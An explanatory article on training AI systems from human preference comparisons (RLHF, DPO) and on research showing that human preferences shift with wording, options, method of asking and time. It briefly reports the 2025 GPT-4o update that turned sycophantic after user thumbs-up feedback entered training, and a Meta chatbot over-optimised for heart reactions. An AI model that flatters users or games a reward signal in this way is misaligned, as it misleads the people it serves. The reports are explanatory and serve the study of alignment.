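# Changing and Context-Dependent Human Preferences and the Limits of One-Shot Preference Elicitation in AI Alignment

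## How AI systems are trained on human preferences

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may be a wrong answer or another question. Developers therefore add a further stage, called post-training, to steer the model towards responses that people want. Much of the evidence about what people want comes from asking them. A person sees two responses to the same request and picks one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the chosen one. Researchers call any procedure that gets people to reveal what they prefer *preference elicitation*. They call the wider effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions or values *alignment*.

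The choices in the dataset stay fixed, but the people who made them may later want something else, or might have chosen differently in another setting. Using the AI system may also change what they want. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for alignment and what developers should do about it.

### Preferences, choices, ratings and values

A choice is an action, such as clicking on one of two answers. A rating is a judgment of a single item, such as four stars or a thumbs-up, often made without seeing an alternative. A preference is the attitude of wanting one thing more than another, which developers hope to infer from the choice or rating. A value, such as honesty or fairness to strangers, is broader than a preference and usually lasts longer. People can judge their own preferences against their values and conclude that they fall short.

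A person's choice between two answers can easily fail to reflect their preferences. Someone who values candour may still choose the flattering review of their short story, and a rater with no preference will still pick an answer if the task requires one.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on choices borrows from revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer what people want from what they do. Alignment adds a further step, from preferences to values. According to IEAI (2026), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that a system that behaves in line with people's preferences will also behave in line with their values.

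### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a dataset of comparisons. In the standard form that Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) describe in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, each comparison consists of a prompt, the response someone preferred and the response they rejected. The developer uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward r. The reward should be higher for responses that people like more.

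The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any gap between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split corresponds to a gap of 0, and a 90% choice rate to a gap of about 2.2. The absolute scores have no meaning, because rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 100.85 and 100.

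The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With a gap of 0.85 in A's favour, the penalty is about 0.36 when the person chose A and 1.20 when the person chose B. If people choose A 70% of the time, this gap gives the lowest average penalty. Developers fit a reward model so that they can score responses that no person has compared.

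In the last step the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximise is the average of

r(x, a) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, a is the response, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

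A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and it is least reliable for responses unlike the ones people compared. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta ran into this problem while training chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. In a live test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

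### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised, goes from the comparisons to the finished language model without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, one can work out which language model would maximise the RLHF objective. Turning that equation round gives the reward that a particular language model would be maximising:

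r(x, a) = τ ln[π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + τ ln Z(x)

A response has a high implicit reward if the new model is more likely to produce it than the reference model was. The term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the developer subtracts the reward of B from the reward of A. The developer then puts the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model directly to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

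In the 70% example, suppose the reference model was equally likely to write A or B. With τ = 1, the optimal model writes A seven times for every three times it writes B, which matches the human split. With τ = 0.5, the ratio is 49 to 9, so the model writes A about 84% of the time. A moderate majority among the people asked can therefore become a much larger majority in the model's outputs. The same holds for RLHF, since both methods have the same optimum.

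Developers can combine DPO with reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues first use DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, then apply reinforcement learning.

### What the formula leaves out

The reward in the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the prompt and the response, with no term for the date or for any circumstance the dataset doesn't record. For instance, the inputs to Meta's reward model are the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the response. These include an annotator's mood or a user's reason for asking only if someone typed it.

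Very different situations can therefore produce the same reward. If people choose A over B in 70% of comparisons, the fitted reward gap is 0.85 whatever the reason for their choices. Seven people in ten might firmly prefer A while the other three firmly prefer B, or everyone might waver between the two. Everyone might prefer A at work and B at home, with 70% of the comparisons made at work. Or everyone might have preferred B until March and A ever since.

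Son and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO in their standard forms assume that the reward stays constant. A real shift in what people prefer therefore looks like noise in the labels. The mathematics allows developers to add recorded circumstances to the prompt or, as Son and colleagues do, to use a version of the formula in which the reward also depends on time. Both remedies need information that a list of preferred and rejected responses does not contain.

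### One-shot, episodic and continual collection

How much the omission matters depends partly on how often developers collect preferences. In *one-shot elicitation*, a developer collects a person's preferences in a single session and treats them as fixed afterwards. In *episodic elicitation*, the developer collects preferences in separate rounds and treats each round as a fixed snapshot, without modelling what happens in between. In *continual collection*, the developer gathers feedback from people as they use the system and retrains the system on it at short intervals. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral Change or Noise?* that alignment methods generally rely on one-shot or episodic collection. "One-shot" alone would be a poor description of how preferences are collected for the large commercial systems of 2025 and 2026.

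Paid comparison work continues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among its reinforcement learning material and states that chats may also enter training when users press a thumbs or feedback button, or otherwise allow it. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data in post-training for the Gemini 3 Pro family and includes user chats with Gemini Apps among the training sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may serve as training data, subject to opt-outs, but does not specify whether they serve as preference feedback.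 None of these documents states how often the company collects preferences or whether it asks the same person more than once.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in 2025, after an update went wrong. In the year after launching GPT-4o, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training. The reward signals came from several sources and covered correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers, among other things. The update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the resulting model was so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the model in a small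 live test had liked it. An earlier OpenAI statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem partly to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Meta's chat characters are the best-documented case of repeated rounds of preference elicitation. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of their model, each time rebuilding part of the training data from the latest user traffic. Annotators reviewed both that traffic and internal test chats, and their comparisons supplied the main reward. The team found users' own signals too noisy for that role and used only two, whether a user gave a thumbs-up and whether they kept chatting, to help select training examples. This fits the definition of episodic elicitation because the snapshots of preferences, though frequent, are separate, and the reward model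 does not represent how preferences changed between them. Some older preference data from Llama 3.1, the model Meta started from, also stayed in the mix.

Other researchers at Meta gave users' reactions a larger role. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that expert annotators following guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities. They trained a reward model to predict which responses would receive a heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot attach to about 0.1% of messages. Adding this reward to the existing ones for helpfulness and safety raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% at a low weight and by 28% at a higher one, but helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. Over-optimising for hearts also led models to end responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Hearts come from a small, self-selected group of users who rate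 a single response rather than compare two, so collecting more of them does not necessarily give a better picture of what people prefer.

The coding tool Cursor comes closest to collecting preferences continually. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns users' responses to the live coding model into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A cycle this short can follow a change in what users want within a day, but it doesn't show why the change happened or whether the tool contributed to it.

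### How researchers use the word "values"

Research papers on alignment seldom separate preferences from values. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers on training language models and other AI systems with human feedback, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 that deal with value alignment, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values. Most (82%) use preferences to represent values, while 9% base values on principles. Only 29 of the 94 report how many people supplied the ratings.

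The sample is biased towards this result, since papers that cite the founding work on human feedback will tend to use preferences. But the vagueness extends beyond this sample. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and also found that authors often use "value alignment" imprecisely.

Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers they reviewed treat values as static, but this figure is much less reliable. Pairs of annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, barely better than chance after correcting for lucky matches, compared with 75% on whether a paper defines values. The coding rule also makes the figure harder to interpret, because it counts values as static if a paper leaves their change unexplained. An author who never considered the question can therefore be grouped with one who believes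 values don't change. The rule counts values as dynamic if they change "over time or in different situations", which groups people who have changed their minds with people who want one thing at work and another at home.

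## Preferences that depend on context

A person's preferences can be settled and still depend on *context*, meaning the circumstances of a choice, including the task, the person's situation, the wording of the question and the other options. For example, someone may consistently want terse answers at work and chatty ones at home. Context affects choice in at least four ways, which don't all raise the same problem. People want different things in different situations. They also express different preferences when the question is reworded, when options are added, and when a researcher asks for a price instead of a choice.

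A person can want different things in different situations and still have one fixed preference ordering, a single ranking of everything they might choose. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, contrast wanting a cold drink on a hot day with the influence of circumstances that ought not to matter. Someone who picks iced tea in July and hot tea in January can have a single ranking, as long as it ranks drinks together with the weather. The weather gives them a reason to switch, but it is much harder to see what reason anyone could have to change their choice when a form describes the same outcome by the number of people who die instead of the number who live.

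### Wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

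Different people answered the two versions, so nobody was seen to contradict themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have taken the sure programme under one description and gambled under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the wording sets a reference point from which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Saving 600 lives then feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the certain option. Similarly, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which favours the gamble.

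This result has held up well. The open-science project FORRT lists four replications of *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* in its replication atlas, all successful. One of them, by Otterbring and colleagues in 2021, reproduced the disease problem with both real and hypothetical diseases. The psychologist David Mandel had proposed that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions would not be equivalent. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect, as they reported in *Exactly*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada.

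### The other options

In the standard economic account of the consumer, each option has a value to the buyer, who chooses the one with the highest value. Under this account, adding a camera to a shop's display may lead some buyers to choose it, but it can't change which of the original cameras a given buyer prefers.

In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky gave 106 people catalogue pages for two Minolta cameras, priced at $169.99 and $239.99. Half chose each camera. Another 115 people saw the same two cameras and a third at $469.99. Of these, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive.

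The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to three options, gives a definite prediction for this case:

P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C))

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the noisy-choice model common in alignment research has a property economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the others. If two cameras split buyers evenly, the model gives them equal rewards, so they should still sell equally when a more expensive camera is added. If 21% of buyers choose the expensive one, each of the other two should get 39.5%.

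The formula can fail even if every buyer has a fixed ranking, because buyers differ and the new camera might take more customers from one of the original cameras than from the other. But it should then take them mainly from the middle camera, which is closer to it in price and quality. Simonson and Tversky found the reverse. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the middle one's share rose from 50% to 72%, a shift too large to put down to chance. They call this a compromise effect and suggest that disadvantages weigh more heavily than advantages. An extreme option has a large disadvantage compared with the opposite extreme, while the middle option has only small disadvantages compared with either.

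The later *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) models the value of each option in two parts. One depends on the trade-offs a person has encountered before, and the other on how the option compares with each of the other options on offer. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot represent the second part, because its input does not include the other responses.

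The evidence is weaker for the attraction effect, a related finding in which adding an inferior option draws people towards the better option it resembles. In *Choice in Context*, 43% of 60 people chose a discounted Panasonic microwave over an Emerson. When another 60 people could also choose a larger Panasonic with a smaller discount, 60% chose the original Panasonic. Other researchers later tried and failed to replicate two of the paper's attraction experiments. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less...*, cite further failures. However, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, committed to their methods in advance and found a robust effect. Its strength varied with the order of the options on the screen and with whether people saw numbers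 or graphics. The attraction effect therefore seems to be real under some forms of presentation, but it can't be assumed to appear whenever an inferior option is added.

### The method of asking

A person who prefers one bet to another should want at least as much money to part with it as to part with the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to make people's choices and prices conflict. One bet in each pair was likely to win a small amount, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was less likely to win but paid more, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The first bet is worth $3.95 on average and the second $3.94.

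In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would accept for it. They chose the likely bet about half the time. Yet 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likely bet. Economists and psychologists call this a *preference reversal*. Reversals in the opposite direction were rare.

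Careless answering produces contradictions too, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out whether it could produce these. Suppose that a person truly favours the likely bet with probability p, whichever way the question comes, and makes independent slips at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The data contain four proportions. Choice and price both favoured the likely bet in 8.5% of cases and the long shot in 45.9%. People chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5%, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Under the carelessness model, the two slip rates cancel out and leave

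p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no combination of true preference and slip rates fits the results. Noise and context-dependence look the same in a single answer. The researchers could tell them apart here only because the same people had answered in two ways.

The reversals persisted when real money was at stake. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets, gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Six reversed every time they chose the likely bet, and five did so sometimes. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the finding, as Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). They listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and designed their own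 studies to remove these flaws, but still found reversals.

Later work by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to the prices people gave. For each pair of bets, they also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular preferences. In the rest, the price a person gave for a bet was inconsistent with their choice between that bet and the fixed sum, and by far the most common cause was pricing the long shot too high. People asked for a price in dollars tend to start from the dollar prize and adjust down too little. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

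Similar reversals occur outside betting. In a road safety study that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same information with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would favour the programme that saved more lives.

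Lee and colleagues looked for a way of eliciting preferences that resists context in 22 studies, and asking people to state prices held up well. In one study, people compared a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away with a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away. Adding a decoy, a one-star restaurant 15 minutes away, raised the share who chose the four-star restaurant over the five-star one from 33% to 63%. When people instead stated how much they would pay for dinner at each, the share who valued the four-star restaurant more was 2% without the decoy and 6% with it, a difference well within chance. Prices also resisted a change of frame in a study with real lotteries. When people chose a ticket to take, 93% preferred the lottery with the larger prize, but when they chose a ticket to give up, only 58% kept it. When people priced the lotteries, the corresponding shares were 93% and 90%.

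But the steady answer is not obviously the right one. Even without a decoy, a third of people chose the nearer restaurant, while almost nobody would pay more to eat there. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a request for a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, and star ratings predict restaurant prices much better than driving time does. If so, the answer is steady partly because it reflects market prices, and it leaves out the preference of a person who really minds the drive.

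### Slovic's thesis that people construct preferences

Slovic concluded from such results that people asked for a preference often form one while answering, based on whatever the question brings to their attention, rather than retrieving one they already hold. This is called *preference construction*. Slovic quotes an analogy from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third, with whom Slovic sides, says they are nothing until he calls them.

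The thesis holds that people construct their answers rather than read them from a complete ranking in their heads, which Slovic calls a "master list". If there is no such list, no method of asking is neutral, and it makes little sense to ask whether choices or prices distort the true ranking less. The thesis does not imply that answers are random or that people have no values. Construction follows patterns, such as starting from a prominent number, or picking the option that is better on the most important attribute because that choice is easy to justify. Slovic also restricts the claim to complex, important and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery, so it does not apply to someone ordering the same coffee they have drunk for ten years.

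The experiments support the thesis but do not quite establish it. They show that answers depend on how people are asked, which would also happen if people had a ranking and every method distorted it slightly. Interviews at the end of Lichtenstein and Slovic's real-money experiment provide evidence for both explanations. The experimenter pressed 11 students who had reversed their preferences to resolve the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, as people might if they recognised a mistake. Three gave in only after the experimenter demonstrated a "money pump", a cycle of trades that would take away their winnings without a single bet being played. Two refused to change either answer and insisted that both expressed their true feelings. One student said that the long shot's worth changed when it was presented alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

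If people do construct preferences, the person asking helps construct them. In a study of environmental values, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that survey designers should see themselves as architects building a defensible answer rather than archaeologists uncovering one. This advice is uncomfortable because architects have discretion over what they build. In AI alignment, that discretion would belong to the developer who writes the rating instructions.

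Among alignment researchers, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, so an AI system should learn those reasons and values and not treat preferences as basic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the thesis to people who rate AI outputs. They suggest that judgments of clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences, while judgments of harm or political neutrality more often do not.

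### Building the context into the outcome

A defender of fixed preferences can reply that the experimenters have described the options too coarsely. The philosopher John Broome examined this reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Maurice can answer the charge that these preferences are circular by saying that staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering are different outcomes, and only the second involves cowardice. There are then four outcomes instead of three, and his preferences among them are not circular.

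Sometimes a person's choices change with context while their preferences stay the same. In Amartya Sen's example, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take one if there were two. The guest has a stable preference for apples and another for good manners, and together they account for both choices without any psychological explanation.

But the same reasoning can make any set of choices look consistent. The 1981 students could say that 200 people saved is a different outcome from 400 people dead out of 600, because it is described in terms of lives saved. Once every difference in context counts as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choices can conflict with a fixed ordering, and the claim that people have one no longer predicts anything. Similarly, a reward model with a separate score for every circumstance would fit all past comparisons perfectly but could not predict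 the next one. If a reward model takes context as an input, someone therefore has to decide which parts of the context to include.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but whether the same event is described with "saved" or "die" is not. This gives the theory content again, but observers can no longer infer a person's preferences from choices alone, because they first need a view about which differences it is reasonable to care about. Maurice also never gets to choose between staying at home with Rome on offer and staying at home with the mountains on offer, because each comes with its own list of alternatives, so his refined ordering contains comparisons that no choice could reveal.

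Another way to defend the idea of fixed preferences is to treat context as information. A buyer who knows little about cameras might infer from the range on display what other people want and what the market offers, and *Extending Compromise Models* discusses how such inferences could generate a compromise effect. The buyer's beliefs would then change while their wants stayed the same. Two results from Simonson and Tversky count against this as a full explanation. The compromise effect persisted when people looked over five cameras, including all three in the experiment, before choosing. In another study, people chose among gifts made up of cash and coupons for books or compact discs. The first gifts they saw priced a coupon at either $5 or $15 in cash, and everyone then chose among gifts that priced it at $10. People could hardly have learned from the earlier offers how much they liked books,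 yet 73% took the gift with more cash after the $5 offers, compared with 47% after the $15 offers.

### Practice and the discovered preference hypothesis

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals, offered a different defence of coherent preferences in 1996. Under the *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have coherent underlying preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, the psychologists mostly observed people's early choices in unfamiliar settings, which are impulsive and easily swayed. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, choices settle, and the settled choices express what the person wanted all along.

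Some evidence suggests that preferences become more consistent with experience. Slovic reports that Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated preference reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Offering incentives alone had not been enough, nor had letting people trade bets in an experimental market. In 1999, Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely studied how people form preferences in a domain new to them, and found that making choices, and having to work at them, helped the preferences stabilise.

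However, practice should make people's answers steadier whether they discover their preferences or construct them, since a person who has worked out an answer once can remember it. A trader who loses money each time their price and their choice disagree will bring the two into line, but the penalty depends only on the mismatch, so it does not favour the true preference over the false one.

One way to separate the two views is to test whether people with different starting points settle on the same preferences. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported such an experiment in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). The researchers played participants an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a sum of money, which was low for some and high for others. Participants then stated how much they would need to be paid to hear noises of various lengths. Everyone wanted more money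 for longer noises, but those who had started with the high sum kept asking for more than those who had started with the low one. Each person's answers were consistent with one another, but they depended on a starting sum that the experimenters had picked.

The hypothesis may still hold for decisions that people make often and whose results they experience, such as what to eat for lunch. It gives less reason to trust preference data for AI systems. A paid annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's medical question never learns which answer would have served the stranger better, so the annotator could do the task a thousand times without the kind of feedback Plott had in mind.

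### Counting only the choices that hold across frames

Economists have to give advice about people's welfare even if people's choices depend on wording. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) without deciding what goes on in anyone's head. They describe a choice situation by two things, the menu X of available options and the frame d, which covers wording, order and any other condition that should make no difference to welfare. C(X, d) is the set of options that the person would be willing to choose. Then

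x is better than y if, for every menu X that contains both and every frame d, y is not in C(X, d).

Option x beats option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This relation can leave many pairs unranked, but it cannot form a cycle as long as people choose something from every menu. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them.

The proposed criterion is cautious, so it can leave options unranked. In the disease problem, at least half of the students would apparently have switched programmes if the wording had changed, and for them the criterion ranks neither programme above the other. Read strictly, it also gives no ranking when someone merely wavers, choosing x nine times out of ten and y once. Applied to a preference dataset, the criterion would keep the easy comparisons and drop many of those on which developers most wanted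 help.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard some choices before applying the test, for instance when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If a misleading label led a shopper to buy the wrong medicine, the analyst could discard that purchase. This does not help much with the disease problem, because both groups read a true description and it is not clear which group made the mistake.

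Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden think the search for the mistake rests on a false picture of the mind. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, the agent has coherent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to undo the distortion. Infante and colleagues object that psychology gives no reason to believe that this inner agent exists.

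Infante and colleagues use the familiar case of a man in a cafeteria who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Behavioural economists tend to assume that one of these choices is an error. Infante and colleagues then imagine a man with the same tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, memory and reasoning, who knows everything about cake, fruit and his own health. He could still want cake more when it is in front of him. Better reasoning removes false beliefs and bad inferences, but a desire that varies with the display need not involve either. So there may be no context-free preference for the economist to recover.

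This objection does less damage to Bernheim and Rangel's strict rule than to the version that lets analysts discard some choices. The strict rule refers only to what people would choose, and under it the cafeteria customer can have no ranking of cake and fruit. Discarding choices requires a theory of error. Some errors, such as misreading a label, are easy to identify without referring to hidden preferences. But an analyst who discards a choice only because it conflicts with the person's other choices is assuming the consistent inner agent whose existence is in dispute.

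## Answers that vary when the question stays the same

People's answers can change when the wording or the options change, but also when the question stays the same. Someone who picks answer A on Monday may pick answer B on Thursday. They may have changed their mind, wavered between two options they liked about equally, misread the screen, or had no opinion on either day. A developer who asks only once cannot notice any of this, because there is no second answer to compare. Several research teams have therefore asked the same people the same questions again days or weeks later.

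### Response instability and model instability

*Response instability* means giving different answers to the same question on different occasions. Keswani and colleagues measure its opposite, response stability:

RS = (times the person gave their more common answer) / (times they answered the question)

With two options, response stability (RS) ranges from 0.5 to 1, and response instability is 1 − RS. Someone who chooses A in eight of ten sessions has a stability of 0.8 and an instability of 0.2.

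These percentages are easy to underestimate. A person who chooses A 86% of the time, independently on each occasion, has an instability of 14%, but any two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who answered by tossing a coin six times would have a measured instability of about 34%, not 50%, because one side usually comes up more often than the other, and the more common answer makes up 66% of the total on average.

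*Model instability* is a shift between sessions in the decision rule that best fits a person's answers. To measure it, researchers ask many different questions in each session and fit a statistical model to each session's answers. They then run the models from two sessions on a large set of random questions and compute

MS = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they pick each option. If they agree on 90% of questions and would agree on 50% by chance, the model stability is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, compared with 1 for two identical models.

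Unstable answers and an unstable decision rule can occur separately. Suppose someone choosing which of two patients should get a kidney always counts one dependent child as equal to five extra years of life. If one patient has two more children and the other would gain ten more years, the two are tied, and the person may choose differently each time even though their rule stays the same. Now suppose that on Monday someone else decides by years of life gained, and on Thursday by time on the waiting list. If one patient in each repeated pair ranks higher on both, this person's answers to those pairs stay the same even though their rule has changed.

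### Choosing between kidney patients

For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 19 and 52 participants, respectively, who answered at least half of the questions.

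In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice. On the three pairs that divided opinion, they gave a different answer 12–14% of the time on average. Boerstler and colleagues put this rate at around 10–18% for controversial pairs across the two studies. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study answered all six repeated pairs the same way every time.

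On all three controversial pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste doesn't explain the changes. For one pair, the average was 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. Mouse slips don't explain them either, since participants in this study had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Having many differences to keep in mind wasn't enough to make people waver, since answers were 99% stable for one pair of patients who differed in five characteristics.

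The closeness of the decision mattered more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic and used the weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the two scores, the less consistently the participant answered. This makes preferences harder to learn, because the close comparisons that reveal the most about where a person draws the line also have the least repeatable answers. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they could alternate without changing their rule.

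Model stability looked worse. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. To see how much of the disagreement came from the fitting, the researchers simulated participants who applied a fixed rule without error. Models of the same simulated participant from different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent instability could come from fitting a model to 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change their decision rule. However, the gap could partly reflect people applying a stable rule inconsistently in close calls, which also affects the fitted models and which the simulation left out.

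Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with eight patient characteristics. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about two days apart. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and was again higher for pairs that were difficult according to the participant's own weights. The researchers then split participants into four groups, using the median on each kind of stability.

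| Answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the characteristic they weighted most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with their weights spread more evenly |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many characteristics, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many characteristics and changed their weights considerably |

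The splits are at the median, so "unstable" means only less stable than the typical participant, and about half of any sample would be labeled that way.

AI models predicted some groups' choices more accurately than others'. A neural network based on the Bradley–Terry formula, trained separately on each participant, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was 5 percentage points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the individual models for all four groups.

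Part of the higher error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time. An error rate that rises over time is better evidence that the person's rule has changed, because people who only wavered around a fixed rule would be as hard to predict in the second session as in the fifth. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rose with the number of questions since training in three of four comparisons. This is not conclusive, because people who lost interest would answer more erratically in later sessions, which would raise the error even if their preferences stayed the same.

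### Fatigue or clearer views

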